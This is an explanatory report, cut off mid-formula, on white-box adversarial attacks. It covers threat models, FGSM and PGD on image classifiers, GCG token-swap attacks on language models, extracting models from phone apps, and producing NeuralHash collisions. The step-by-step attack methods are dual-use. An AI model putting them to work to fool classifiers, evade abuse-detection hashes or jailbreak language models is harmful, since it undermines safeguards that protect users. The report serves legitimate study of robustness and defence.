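# White-box adversarial attacks: what access to a model's gradients allows and what it shows about real-world risk

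## What an adversarial attack is and what a threat model specifies

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign pictures to a fixed list of categories, but the first attacks were on spam filters, and researchers have since used related attacks on malware detectors, speech recognisers and chatbots. The most effective attacks use the model's gradients, which describe how its output responds to a small change in each input value. An attacker needs a working copy of the model to compute these exactly, and someone attacking a commercial product may well not have one. A published success rate therefore means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker has access to and what the attacker can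 change.

### The classifier and its two gradients

Take a classifier for traffic signs. Its input, x, is a photograph in the form of a list of numbers: a colour image 32 pixels on a side has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, each between 0 and 1. The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers, combining them with a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights (written θ), and produces one raw score for each type of sign. These raw scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

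p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are only three types of sign, and a photograph produces logits of 6 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "give way". The probabilities are about 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%, so the classifier outputs "stop".

The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that grows as the output gets worse, given the correct label y. A common choice is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For the photograph above, the loss is about 0.02. If the probability of "stop" fell to 1%, the loss would be 4.6.

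Training and attacking both work on this number. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, put the two problems side by side:

- Training: choose θ to minimise L(θ, x, y), with the examples x held fixed.
- Attack: choose δ to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with the weights θ held fixed.

The symbol δ is the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to the input. Training software adjusts the model using the weight gradient, ∂L/∂θ, which has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The attack uses the input gradient, ∂L/∂x, which has one entry per input value, so 3,072 for the small photograph. If the entry for a pixel value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02.

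A linear model shows how attacking a model differs from training it. Its score is g = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is the weights and b is a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is x, so someone training the model needs data to know which way to adjust the weights. An attacker changes the input instead, and because the gradient with respect to the input is w, they need the weights to know which way to change it.

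### Adversarial examples

The altered input, x + δ, is the adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as NIST AI 100-2 E2025, defines it as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that only some authors also require the model to have classified the original correctly. Without that requirement, a classifier that already gets 5% of its signs wrong could give an attack a 5% success rate before the attacker changes anything.

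An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these conditions as C(x_adv) ≠ y and C(x_adv) = y*, where C(x_adv) is the classifier's answer for the adversarial input, y is the correct class and y* is the wrong class the attacker chose. Any input that meets the second condition also meets the first, so targeted attacks are usually harder. A defence that withstands untargeted attacks is therefore stronger than one that withstands only targeted attacks, as *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) points out.

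The word "targeted" has a second meaning in the older security literature. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses "targeted" for an attack on particular inputs, such as those of one user, and "error-specific" for an attack that aims at one chosen wrong class.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea back to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but the first attacks on a practical classifier date from 2004 and concern email. Spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a formal game against a naive Bayes filter, which scores each feature of a message for how strongly it suggests spam, adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold. The spammer in this game knows every score. Each possible change to the message has a cost and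 lowers the total by a known amount, so the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and sends the altered message only if the cost is less than the gain. The search uses no gradients. It is a variant of the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most value into a limited space, and the paper solves it approximately by dynamic programming.

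In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek soon called it unrealistic to assume that this spammer had perfect knowledge of the filter. They devised ways to learn enough about a linear filter to attack it without such knowledge. Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has.

These early attacks suited linear classifiers, and for some years it seemed plausible that nonlinear ones would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked for only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli recall reading this and asking what would happen if the attack were designed for nonlinear models. Such an attack can use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a function changes fastest, whether the function is linear or not. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning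 at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient to disguise malicious PDF files from detectors that counted keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear detector almost every time, and the method also worked against nonlinear ones.

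Independently in the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, New York University and elsewhere used gradients to study what image networks had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, yet much more effective than random noise. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered inputs "adversarial examples", a term still in use.

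The paper by Szegedy's group also led many people to date the start of the field to its publication, which security researchers dispute. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) still use that date in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception, and they also reject the belief that came with it, that an adversarial example must involve the smallest possible change. Szegedy's group minimised the change because they were studying how sensitive networks are. An attacker who can make a larger change has no reason to stop where the label only just flips, and would do better to make the model as confident in the wrong answer as the permitted change allows.

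### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model has to specify how much an attacker may change the input. Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and include this limit under capability. Treating the limit as a separate fourth part is clearer, because an experimenter can vary it while keeping the goal, knowledge and capability fixed.

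A convenient example is a traffic-sign classifier, a network trained on either GTSRB (photographs of German signs) or LISA (photographs of American signs). Its input is a picture already cropped to a single sign. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that researchers often test attacks on these two datasets after first developing them on general image collections.

The attacker's goal is to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, which is a targeted attack. Other goals are possible with the same classifier. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), any wrong label counts as success. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the attacker puts up something that looks like a company logo or graffiti where there is no real sign, and the car's software reads it as a particular traffic sign.

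**Knowledge.** The attacker knows the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its weights, and any cropping, resizing or rescaling the software applies to a photograph before the network receives it, but does not have the training photographs.

**Capability.** The attacker can alter any pixel of the digital image after the camera has taken it and before the classifier receives it. This is a strong assumption, and Carlini and colleagues remark that papers often make it without saying so. A person at the roadside with stickers can change only the sign. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) also distinguishes knowing something from being able to alter it. The attacker in this example can read the weights of a copy but cannot rewrite those in the car, which would make altering the image unnecessary.

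The **limit** in this threat model is that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget (max_i |δ_i| ≤ ε). On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, ε might be 8. The reasoning is that a small enough change cannot turn a stop sign into some other sign, so if the classifier's answer changes, the new answer must be an error. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test against. Other settings need different limits. Altered malware must still work as malware, however many bytes the attacker changes, and a roadside logo or graffiti must look ordinary enough that drivers and the authorities ignore it.

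Changing any one of the four gives a different experiment. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Carlini and colleagues apply the same standard to defences. If designers claim that their defence resists changes up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes may be informative, but it has not broken the defence. If they state no threat model, nobody can say what would count as breaking it.

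The same paper notes in a footnote that the attack on road signs is a favourite in the literature, yet real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. The four parts of the threat model describe what an attacker wants and can do, but not whether such an attacker exists.

### White, grey and black boxes

Most papers compress the knowledge part into a colour. Vassilev and colleagues give these definitions in the NIST taxonomy:

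- White-box: the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers, which the developer chooses before training).
- Black-box: the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs.
- Grey-box: anything in between. The attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or might know the model and its weights but not the training data.

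Under a literal reading of the last example, someone who downloads a model's architecture and weights from a public website, but not its training data, has only grey-box access, even though they can compute every gradient exactly. NIST does not use this definition consistently. Its chapter on evasion (attacks that alter the input of a finished model) describes white-box knowledge as the architecture and parameters, with no mention of data.

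The mathematics favours the narrower version. Biggio and colleagues write out the input gradient for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1. In slightly changed notation, the entry for input value x_i is

∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) Σ_k w_k h_k (1 − h_k) v_ki

where v_ki is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, w_k is the weight from that unit to the output, and h_k is the unit's activation, the value it takes for this input. An attacker with the weights gets g and every h_k by running x through the network once. No training example appears anywhere in the formula. Kernel support vector machines, an older type of classifier, look like an exception, since their gradient is a sum over training points, but the finished model stores the points it needs, so whoever holds the model holds them too. In 2013 the same group left training data out of what they called "perfect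 knowledge". By 2017 Biggio and Roli had put it in.

Training data helps an attacker who lacks the weights, because it makes it easier to train a substitute model and attack that instead. This may be why papers classify access to it so differently. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) counts it as white-box knowledge. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) classifies an attack as grey-box if the attacker has access to similar data, and Carlini and colleagues treat an attack with access to the training data as one kind of black-box attack.

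Sources also disagree about what to call an attack in which someone sends thousands of images to a hidden model and studies the answers. NIST calls this black-box. Zhang and colleagues call it grey-box because the answers reveal information about the target, and they reserve "black-box" for transfer attacks, in which the attacker works entirely on a substitute model. They acknowledge that this departs from tradition, but *Adversarial Wear and Tear* also applies "gray-box" to an attacker who sees only the classifier's confidence scores.

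| What the attacker holds | Exact input gradient? | Vassilev and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, weights, training data | Yes | White | White | White |
| Architecture and weights | Yes | Grey by definition, white in the evasion chapter | Grey, read literally | White |
| Architecture only | No | Grey | Grey | No label given |
| Answers to queries | No | Black | Grey | Black |
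| A substitute model only | No | Black | Black | Black |

The second column matters most for gradient-based attacks. From here on, white-box access means knowing enough about the model to compute exact input gradients, with or without the training data. This report follows NIST in counting query attacks as black-box.

The choice of label also affects counts of what researchers study. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) sorts 65 works on chatbots that accept images, sound or video as well as text. Of these, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture. Under Zhang's convention, every query attack among the 36 would count as grey-box, which might make grey-box one of the largest groups instead of the smallest.

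*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a fourth category to the scheme, "no-box", for an attacker with no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it. Suya and Hong (2023), in *SoK*, instead sort black-box attacks by how detailed the model's answers are, whether the attacker can send queries at all, and how much other data the attacker has and how good it is. Biggio and Roli had already described the attacker's knowledge as a list of components, each either known or estimated. They doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge at all, since a person attacking a sign classifier at least knows that it classifies signs, and so has a fair idea of what its training pictures looked like. Such a list is longer than a colour label but less ambiguous. For the stop-sign attacker it would be: architecture, weights and preprocessing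 known; training photographs unknown; queries unlimited, since the attacker can run the copy as often as needed.

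## How gradients are turned into an input perturbation

To produce a perturbation, the stop-sign attacker runs the photograph through their copy of the classifier and measures how far the output is from the one they want. They then calculate how each pixel value affects that distance, adjust the pixels to reduce it, and repeat the process.

### One step of an attack

The attacker first preprocesses the photograph as the target software would, such as by cropping it and rescaling its pixel values, and then runs it through the model to get logits and probabilities. Reproducing this exactly requires knowing the preprocessing, the architecture and the weights.

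The attacker then chooses a loss, a single number for the attack to raise or lower. The loss is computed from the class probabilities because they change smoothly with the input. The predicted label stays at "stop" through most small changes and then jumps, so it has no slope to follow. An untargeted attack raises −log p for "stop", and a targeted attack lowers −log p for the chosen class. For the photograph with logits of 6, 2 and 1, the targeted loss for "speed limit" starts at about 4.0.

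The choice of loss can decide whether the attack works. When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the logits, so a loss that uses the probabilities can be almost flat. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven losses on handwritten digits, as part of an attack that also penalises visual difference. One of them was

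max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0 )

This is the gap between the logit of the target class t and the highest logit among the other classes, and it falls to zero once the two are equal. For the stop-sign photograph, it starts at 6 − 2 = 4. With this loss, the attack got every digit classified as its randomly chosen target class. When the same formula used probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded for only 44% to 74% of digits, depending on how it kept the pixels within the valid range.

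The backward pass then gives the slope of the loss for every pixel value. For a network with d layers, Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, write this as a product:

∂L/∂x = M_1 M_2 … M_{d−1} W_d ∂L/∂z

Here z is the logits, W_d is the last layer's weights, and each M_i combines the weights of layer i with the slope of its activation function, the nonlinear function the layer applies to its sums. The calculation runs from right to left, starting with the effect of each logit on the loss. For the stop-sign photograph and an untargeted attack, these effects are −0.024, 0.018 and 0.007. Multiplying by W_d gives the effect of each unit in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. Training software already does nearly all of this to find the weight gradients, and standard machine-learning libraries can also return the input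 gradient. Every stage needs a usable slope, because a stage whose slope is zero everywhere makes the whole product zero.

Finally, the attacker changes the pixels and clips them. In the most common version every value moves by the same small amount, α, in the direction that helps the attack. Clipping then returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combine the perturbation budget and the pixel scale in one formula:

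new value = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, x′ } }

where x is the original value and x′ is the value after the step. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 250 can go down to 242 but only up to 255.

| Stage | What the attacker must hold |
|---|---|
| Prepare the image | The preprocessing |
| Forward pass | The architecture and weights |
| Loss | A differentiable measure of the goal and, for a targeted attack, the target class |
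| Backward pass | The architecture and weights again, and a differentiable path from the pixels to the loss |
| Update and clip | The original image, the budget and the range of valid values |

The attacker needs neither the training data nor the developer's training settings, and can compute the perturbation without contacting the deployed system. They don't need the correct label either. One of Kurakin and colleagues' methods runs the model on the original image, finds the class with the lowest probability, and perturbs the image to push the model's prediction toward that class.

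### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step and uses the whole budget at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, often shortened to FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry and −1 for a negative one. It discards the size of each entry because the limit on the perturbation applies to each input value separately. Close to the original image, the loss changes by roughly Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the gradient entry for input value i and δ_i is the change to that value. If no δ_i may exceed ε in size, each term is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as g_i. The loss then rises by about ε Σ |g_i|. A pixel with little influence moves as far as one with a lot, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can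 move. If the limit applied to the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation instead, the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to support their argument that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions. Earlier researchers had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. For a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

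Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so together they add 1.0. On the usual pixel scale, each input has moved by about 2.5 levels out of 255, which nobody would notice. If the classifier chooses between two classes by whether the score is above zero, a score of −0.5 becomes +0.5 and the predicted class changes.

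Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change is typically √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a neural network the linear formula is only an approximation, but with the same budget the attack still made a network misclassify 89.4% of digits. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each pixel in these images is essentially either ink or no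 ink, so people can still read the digits easily. In a demonstration on a photograph, changing pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store was enough to alter the label.

Carlini and Wagner later found some direct support for the linear account. For two datasets, they moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version, and the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9.

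### Why many small steps beat one large step

The linear approximation gets worse with distance from the original input. Kurakin and colleagues ran the single-step attack on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Even at ε = 2 the attack halved the classifier's accuracy, but increasing ε further made little difference until it reached 32, where the perturbation is easy to see.

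A single large step can overshoot because the gradient describes the slope only at the original image. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel gets brighter by up to three levels, and then falls. The gradient at the start points upwards, so a single step of eight levels goes past the peak and may leave the loss lower than before. An attacker who changes the pixel one level at a time and recomputes the gradient after each step will stay close to the peak. The pixels also interact, so the best direction for one can reverse once the others have changed.

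Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method repeats the sign step with a step size of α = 1, clipping after each step to keep the input within ε of the original. For ε = 8, they used ten steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the search from random points within that limit and made this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test of a model's resistance. It is called descent even though an untargeted attack increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

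1. Choose a random starting point x_0 in which every value is within ε of the original.
2. Compute the input gradient g of the loss at the current point, x_t.
3. Move every value by α: x′ = x_t + α · sign(g).
4. Project x′ back onto the budget, by moving any value that is more than ε from the original to the nearest value allowed. Clip to the valid pixel range. The result is x_{t+1}.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
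6. Start again from a new random point, as often as the attacker can afford, and keep the result with the highest loss.

The step size and number of steps have to suit the budget. For small colour photographs with ε = 8, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with seven steps of size 2. These add up to 14, so a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget with steps left to reverse direction. For handwritten digits, on a scale of 0 to 1 with ε = 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01.

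The benefit of extra effort shows most clearly on a model that resists the weaker attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples and then attacked it in several ways with the same budget:

| Attack on the digit classifier | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
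| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Testing this classifier with only the single-step attack would give an error rate of 4.4%, but the strongest attack in the table raises it to 10.7%. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the same way on colour photographs showed a similar gap, with accuracy of 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

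Against an undefended model, the main benefit of extra steps is a smaller perturbation. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) tried a range of budgets on 1,000 ImageNet images and kept the smallest successful change for each. The single-step attack fooled the classifier on 88% of the images it had classified correctly. Twenty steps fooled it on all of them, with changes about half as large on average, and a hundred steps did no better. When the budget is very small, one step may be almost as good as many. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss is then often close enough to linear for both attacks to arrive at similar examples.

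Random restarts reduce the risk that the search gets stuck at a local maximum where the loss is low. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Restarts still lowered accuracy in the table above, probably because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the model's answer for an image that was already close to being misclassified.

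A random start also contains no information about the image or the target. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to propose a starting perturbation. They attacked chatbots that accept images, using gradients from other models they held. The attack succeeded 63.4% of the time after 50 steps from the proposed start, compared with 61.6% after 300 steps from a random one.

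### What breaks the procedure

The calculation treats pixel values as continuous, but common image formats such as PNG and JPEG store whole numbers. If an attack moves a pixel from 100 to 100.3, rounding returns it to 100 and erases the change. Rounding matters more when the changes are small. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rounded the output of several attacks on a classifier of small photographs. PGD, with a generous budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, still succeeded 98.2% of the time, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, succeeded only 24.1% of the time. Dropping the decimals instead of rounding left the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack at 88.6%, probably because this turns 99.8 into 99, which enlarges a small downward change from 100 instead of undoing it.

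An attacker who knows about the rounding can allow for it. Zhu and colleagues used the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, and the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack returned to 99.2%. Carlini and Wagner repaired their rounded images by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and report that this never failed. Zhang and colleagues rounded after every step so that later steps could correct for the rounding. With 20 steps on ImageNet, their attack succeeded on every image whether they rounded at each step or only at the end, but rounding at each step reduced the average size of the change from 1.44 to 0.41.

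Resizing and compression cause more trouble if the attacker does not know about them. Suppose the target software shrinks a photograph by averaging each block of four pixels. If the attack has changed the four by +8, −8, +8 and −8, the average does not change. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can treat it as an extra first layer of the model. The backward pass then computes the same slope for all four pixels, so the attack changes them in the same direction.

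JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. *Feature Distillation* (2018) explains that this can remove a perturbation smaller than the step, but a value near a rounding threshold may round to a different multiple and change by more than the attacker intended. Kurakin and colleagues tested several image transformations on adversarial images with ε = 16. Blurring, added noise and JPEG compression could each restore the correct label for a large share of the images, up to 80–90% for iterative attacks. Changing brightness or contrast restored fewer than 5% for the single-step and basic iterative attacks. The single-step images survived best overall. Iterative attacks seem to depend on finer adjustments to exact pixel values, which makes them stronger on the original model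 but easier to undo.

Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful slope. A rounding function's output is constant between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If the target software includes such a step, the backward pass returns a gradient of zeros, even though changing the input can still change the output. Attackers usually get round this by running the real operation on the forward pass and treating it on the backward pass as if it had left its input unchanged. This trick is called the straight-through estimator. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) notes that developers already use it to train networks with low-precision weights, and that it is essentially the same as a technique for attacking defences that mask gradients.

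The resulting gradient is approximate, but it can be good enough for an attack and occasionally works better than the exact one. Li and colleagues deliberately left out the slopes of some activation functions on the backward pass, and their attacks were stronger than those using the exact gradient with the same settings. They proved a version of this result for small attack steps on two-layer networks with random weights, and found the same effect in experiments on larger image classifiers.

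Text is harder to attack this way because a token can't be changed by a small amount. A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The attacker can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, but a slightly altered embedding generally matches no token, so it can't be entered as text. The smallest possible change is to swap one token for another. The attacker can estimate how much a swap would change the loss by computing g·(e_new − e_old), where g is the gradient at that position and e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. This assumes that the loss is linear over the whole jump, which is often wrong, so the attacker uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues,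 2024) uses an attack of this kind called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It adds ten arbitrary tokens to the end of a prompt, uses the gradient to shortlist single-token swaps, runs the model on them, and keeps the best one for the next round. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that perturbing the model's internal values directly is easier than searching over tokens. Developers can do this when they train a model to resist attacks, but it isn't possible for someone who can only submit text.

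### What an attack costs to compute

Each gradient step on an image requires one forward pass and one backward pass. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.5 seconds for 100 steps on an ImageNet image, depending on the attack. Li and colleagues report that attacks usually take at most several hundred iterations, while training can take tens of thousands, and each training iteration typically processes a whole batch of examples.

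Attacks through larger models still take little computation. In Shahgir and colleagues' experiments, two existing attacks took 300 steps through three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The attacks used 56 and 57 trillion arithmetic operations per image. A modern data-centre graphics processor can perform hundreds of trillions per second at its peak, so the arithmetic takes seconds. A third attack, which processed ten crops of the image at every step, used 1,366 trillion.

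Howe and colleagues attacked spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 128 rounds of GCG. Attacking one message took roughly between a ten-millionth and a millionth of the computation used to pretrain the model. Limited computing power is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who already has the weights and needs only a few adversarial examples.

Developers who train a model to resist attacks need much more computation, because they have to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. He et al. estimate that in one such method for language models, which perturbs the model's internal values, eight PGD steps per update take about two-thirds of the total computation.

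## How attackers obtain a model's weights, and when part of the model is enough

Finding a perturbation takes little compute once an attacker has the model's weights, so getting the weights is often the hard part. If the developer has published them, this takes no effort. Otherwise, the attacker may be able to extract the model from a phone, steal it from a server, or train an imitation of it. An attacker who has only one component of a larger system can sometimes use it to attack the whole system.

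### Openly published weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The download normally includes the architecture and the preprocessing code, so an attacker can use it to compute exact input gradients. This doesn't require the training data, which is rarely included. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed how to reproduce its training data.

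In late 2026 the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap also varies by skill, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

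Developers also use these models heavily. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, had open weights. In a survey Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's model traffic, and Mozilla found that open models reach production less often than closed ones. Even so, attackers can probably compute exact gradients for the models behind a large share of AI products.

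The weights of the leading closed models are not available, even if open models are nearly as capable. Gradients from Kimi K3.1 Pro are exact only for that model. An attacker could develop an attack on Claude using Kimi K3.1 Pro as a substitute, but two models with the same benchmark score can respond quite differently to a small change in the input.

If a product runs on an open model, the attacker still has to find out which model and version it uses, and whether the developer has trained it further. A language model's gradients also depend on its whole input, including any hidden instructions the developer puts before the user's message. An attacker who has the right weights but doesn't know those instructions can only approximate the gradients.

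### Models inside phones and other devices

Many apps run a model on the phone itself, which avoids sending the user's data to a server but gives the model file to anyone who installs the app. The file format has given developers some protection, because the software that runs models on phones usually supports only the forward pass. Earlier attackers therefore looked for a similar public model, or trained a similar one themselves, and used it to compute their perturbations.

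Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, tested how much protection TensorFlow Lite, the most popular model format for phones, gives. They searched 173,905 recent Android apps and extracted 244 models in this format. They then tried to convert the models into PyTorch, a standard research format that supports the backward pass, but existing tools worked for only 16.

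Most failures came from changes that developers make so that models run faster on phones, such as storing numbers as 8-bit integers. Zhou and colleagues wrote a tool, REOM, that makes three kinds of repair:

- It removes extra operations that the conversion has inserted and that have no usable gradient.
- It replaces phone-specific operations with ordinary arithmetic. For example, an operation that turns decimals into 8-bit integers becomes a division, an addition and a clip to the range 0 to 255.
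- For an operation it does not recognise, it looks for a standard one with a similar name, runs both on 100 random inputs, and accepts the replacement if the outputs are close enough.

With these repairs, 226 of the 244 models converted. The other 18 contained custom or outdated operations with no close match. An attacker targeting a particular app could presumably write the missing operations by hand.

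The converted models were close copies. For most, the average output differed from the original's by less than 0.1% of the output range, and on nine image classifiers the accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues used the converted copies of these nine to compute attacks, then tested the altered images on the original phone models. With the largest of three perturbation budgets, untargeted PGD fooled the originals on 96% to 100% of the images they had classified correctly. The same attack fooled them on 2% to 41% when it was computed on a similar public model.

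In the paper's more dramatic headline result, success rose from 10% to 89% while the perturbation became a hundred times smaller, but this result comes from a single classifier of general photographs. With that smallest perturbation budget, the attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on four of the nine models. The comparison at the same budget is a better measure of what the weights add, and it still shows a large advantage for the attacker who has them.

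Developers can make extraction harder. Zhou and colleagues suggest splitting a model across several files, so that the attacker must read the app's code to reassemble it, or replacing the names of operations with random strings. Both measures could slow the app down, and neither makes extraction impossible, because the phone must still be able to run the model.

### Apple's NeuralHash

The best-known extraction from a consumer device happened in August 2021, after Apple announced a system to detect child sexual abuse material in photographs that users upload to iCloud. The system relied on NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that turns an image into a short code and is meant to give similar images the same code. The user's device would compute the code and compare it with an encrypted database of codes for known illegal images.

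A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash already in Apple's phone software, rebuilt it in Python, and published instructions. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that another user soon produced a collision, two different images to which NeuralHash assigns the same code.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the NeuralHash network from a Mac and showed how to produce collisions in bulk. NeuralHash shrinks an image to 360 × 360 pixels and runs it through a neural network with 1.8 million parameters, which outputs 128 numbers. NeuralHash then multiplies these by a fixed matrix to get 96 numbers, y_1 to y_96, and keeps only their signs (1 for positive, 0 for negative) as the image's 96-bit code.

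The signs have no usable slope, so the attack works on the numbers just before that step. Its main loss is

(1/96) Σ_i max(0, −y_i s_i)

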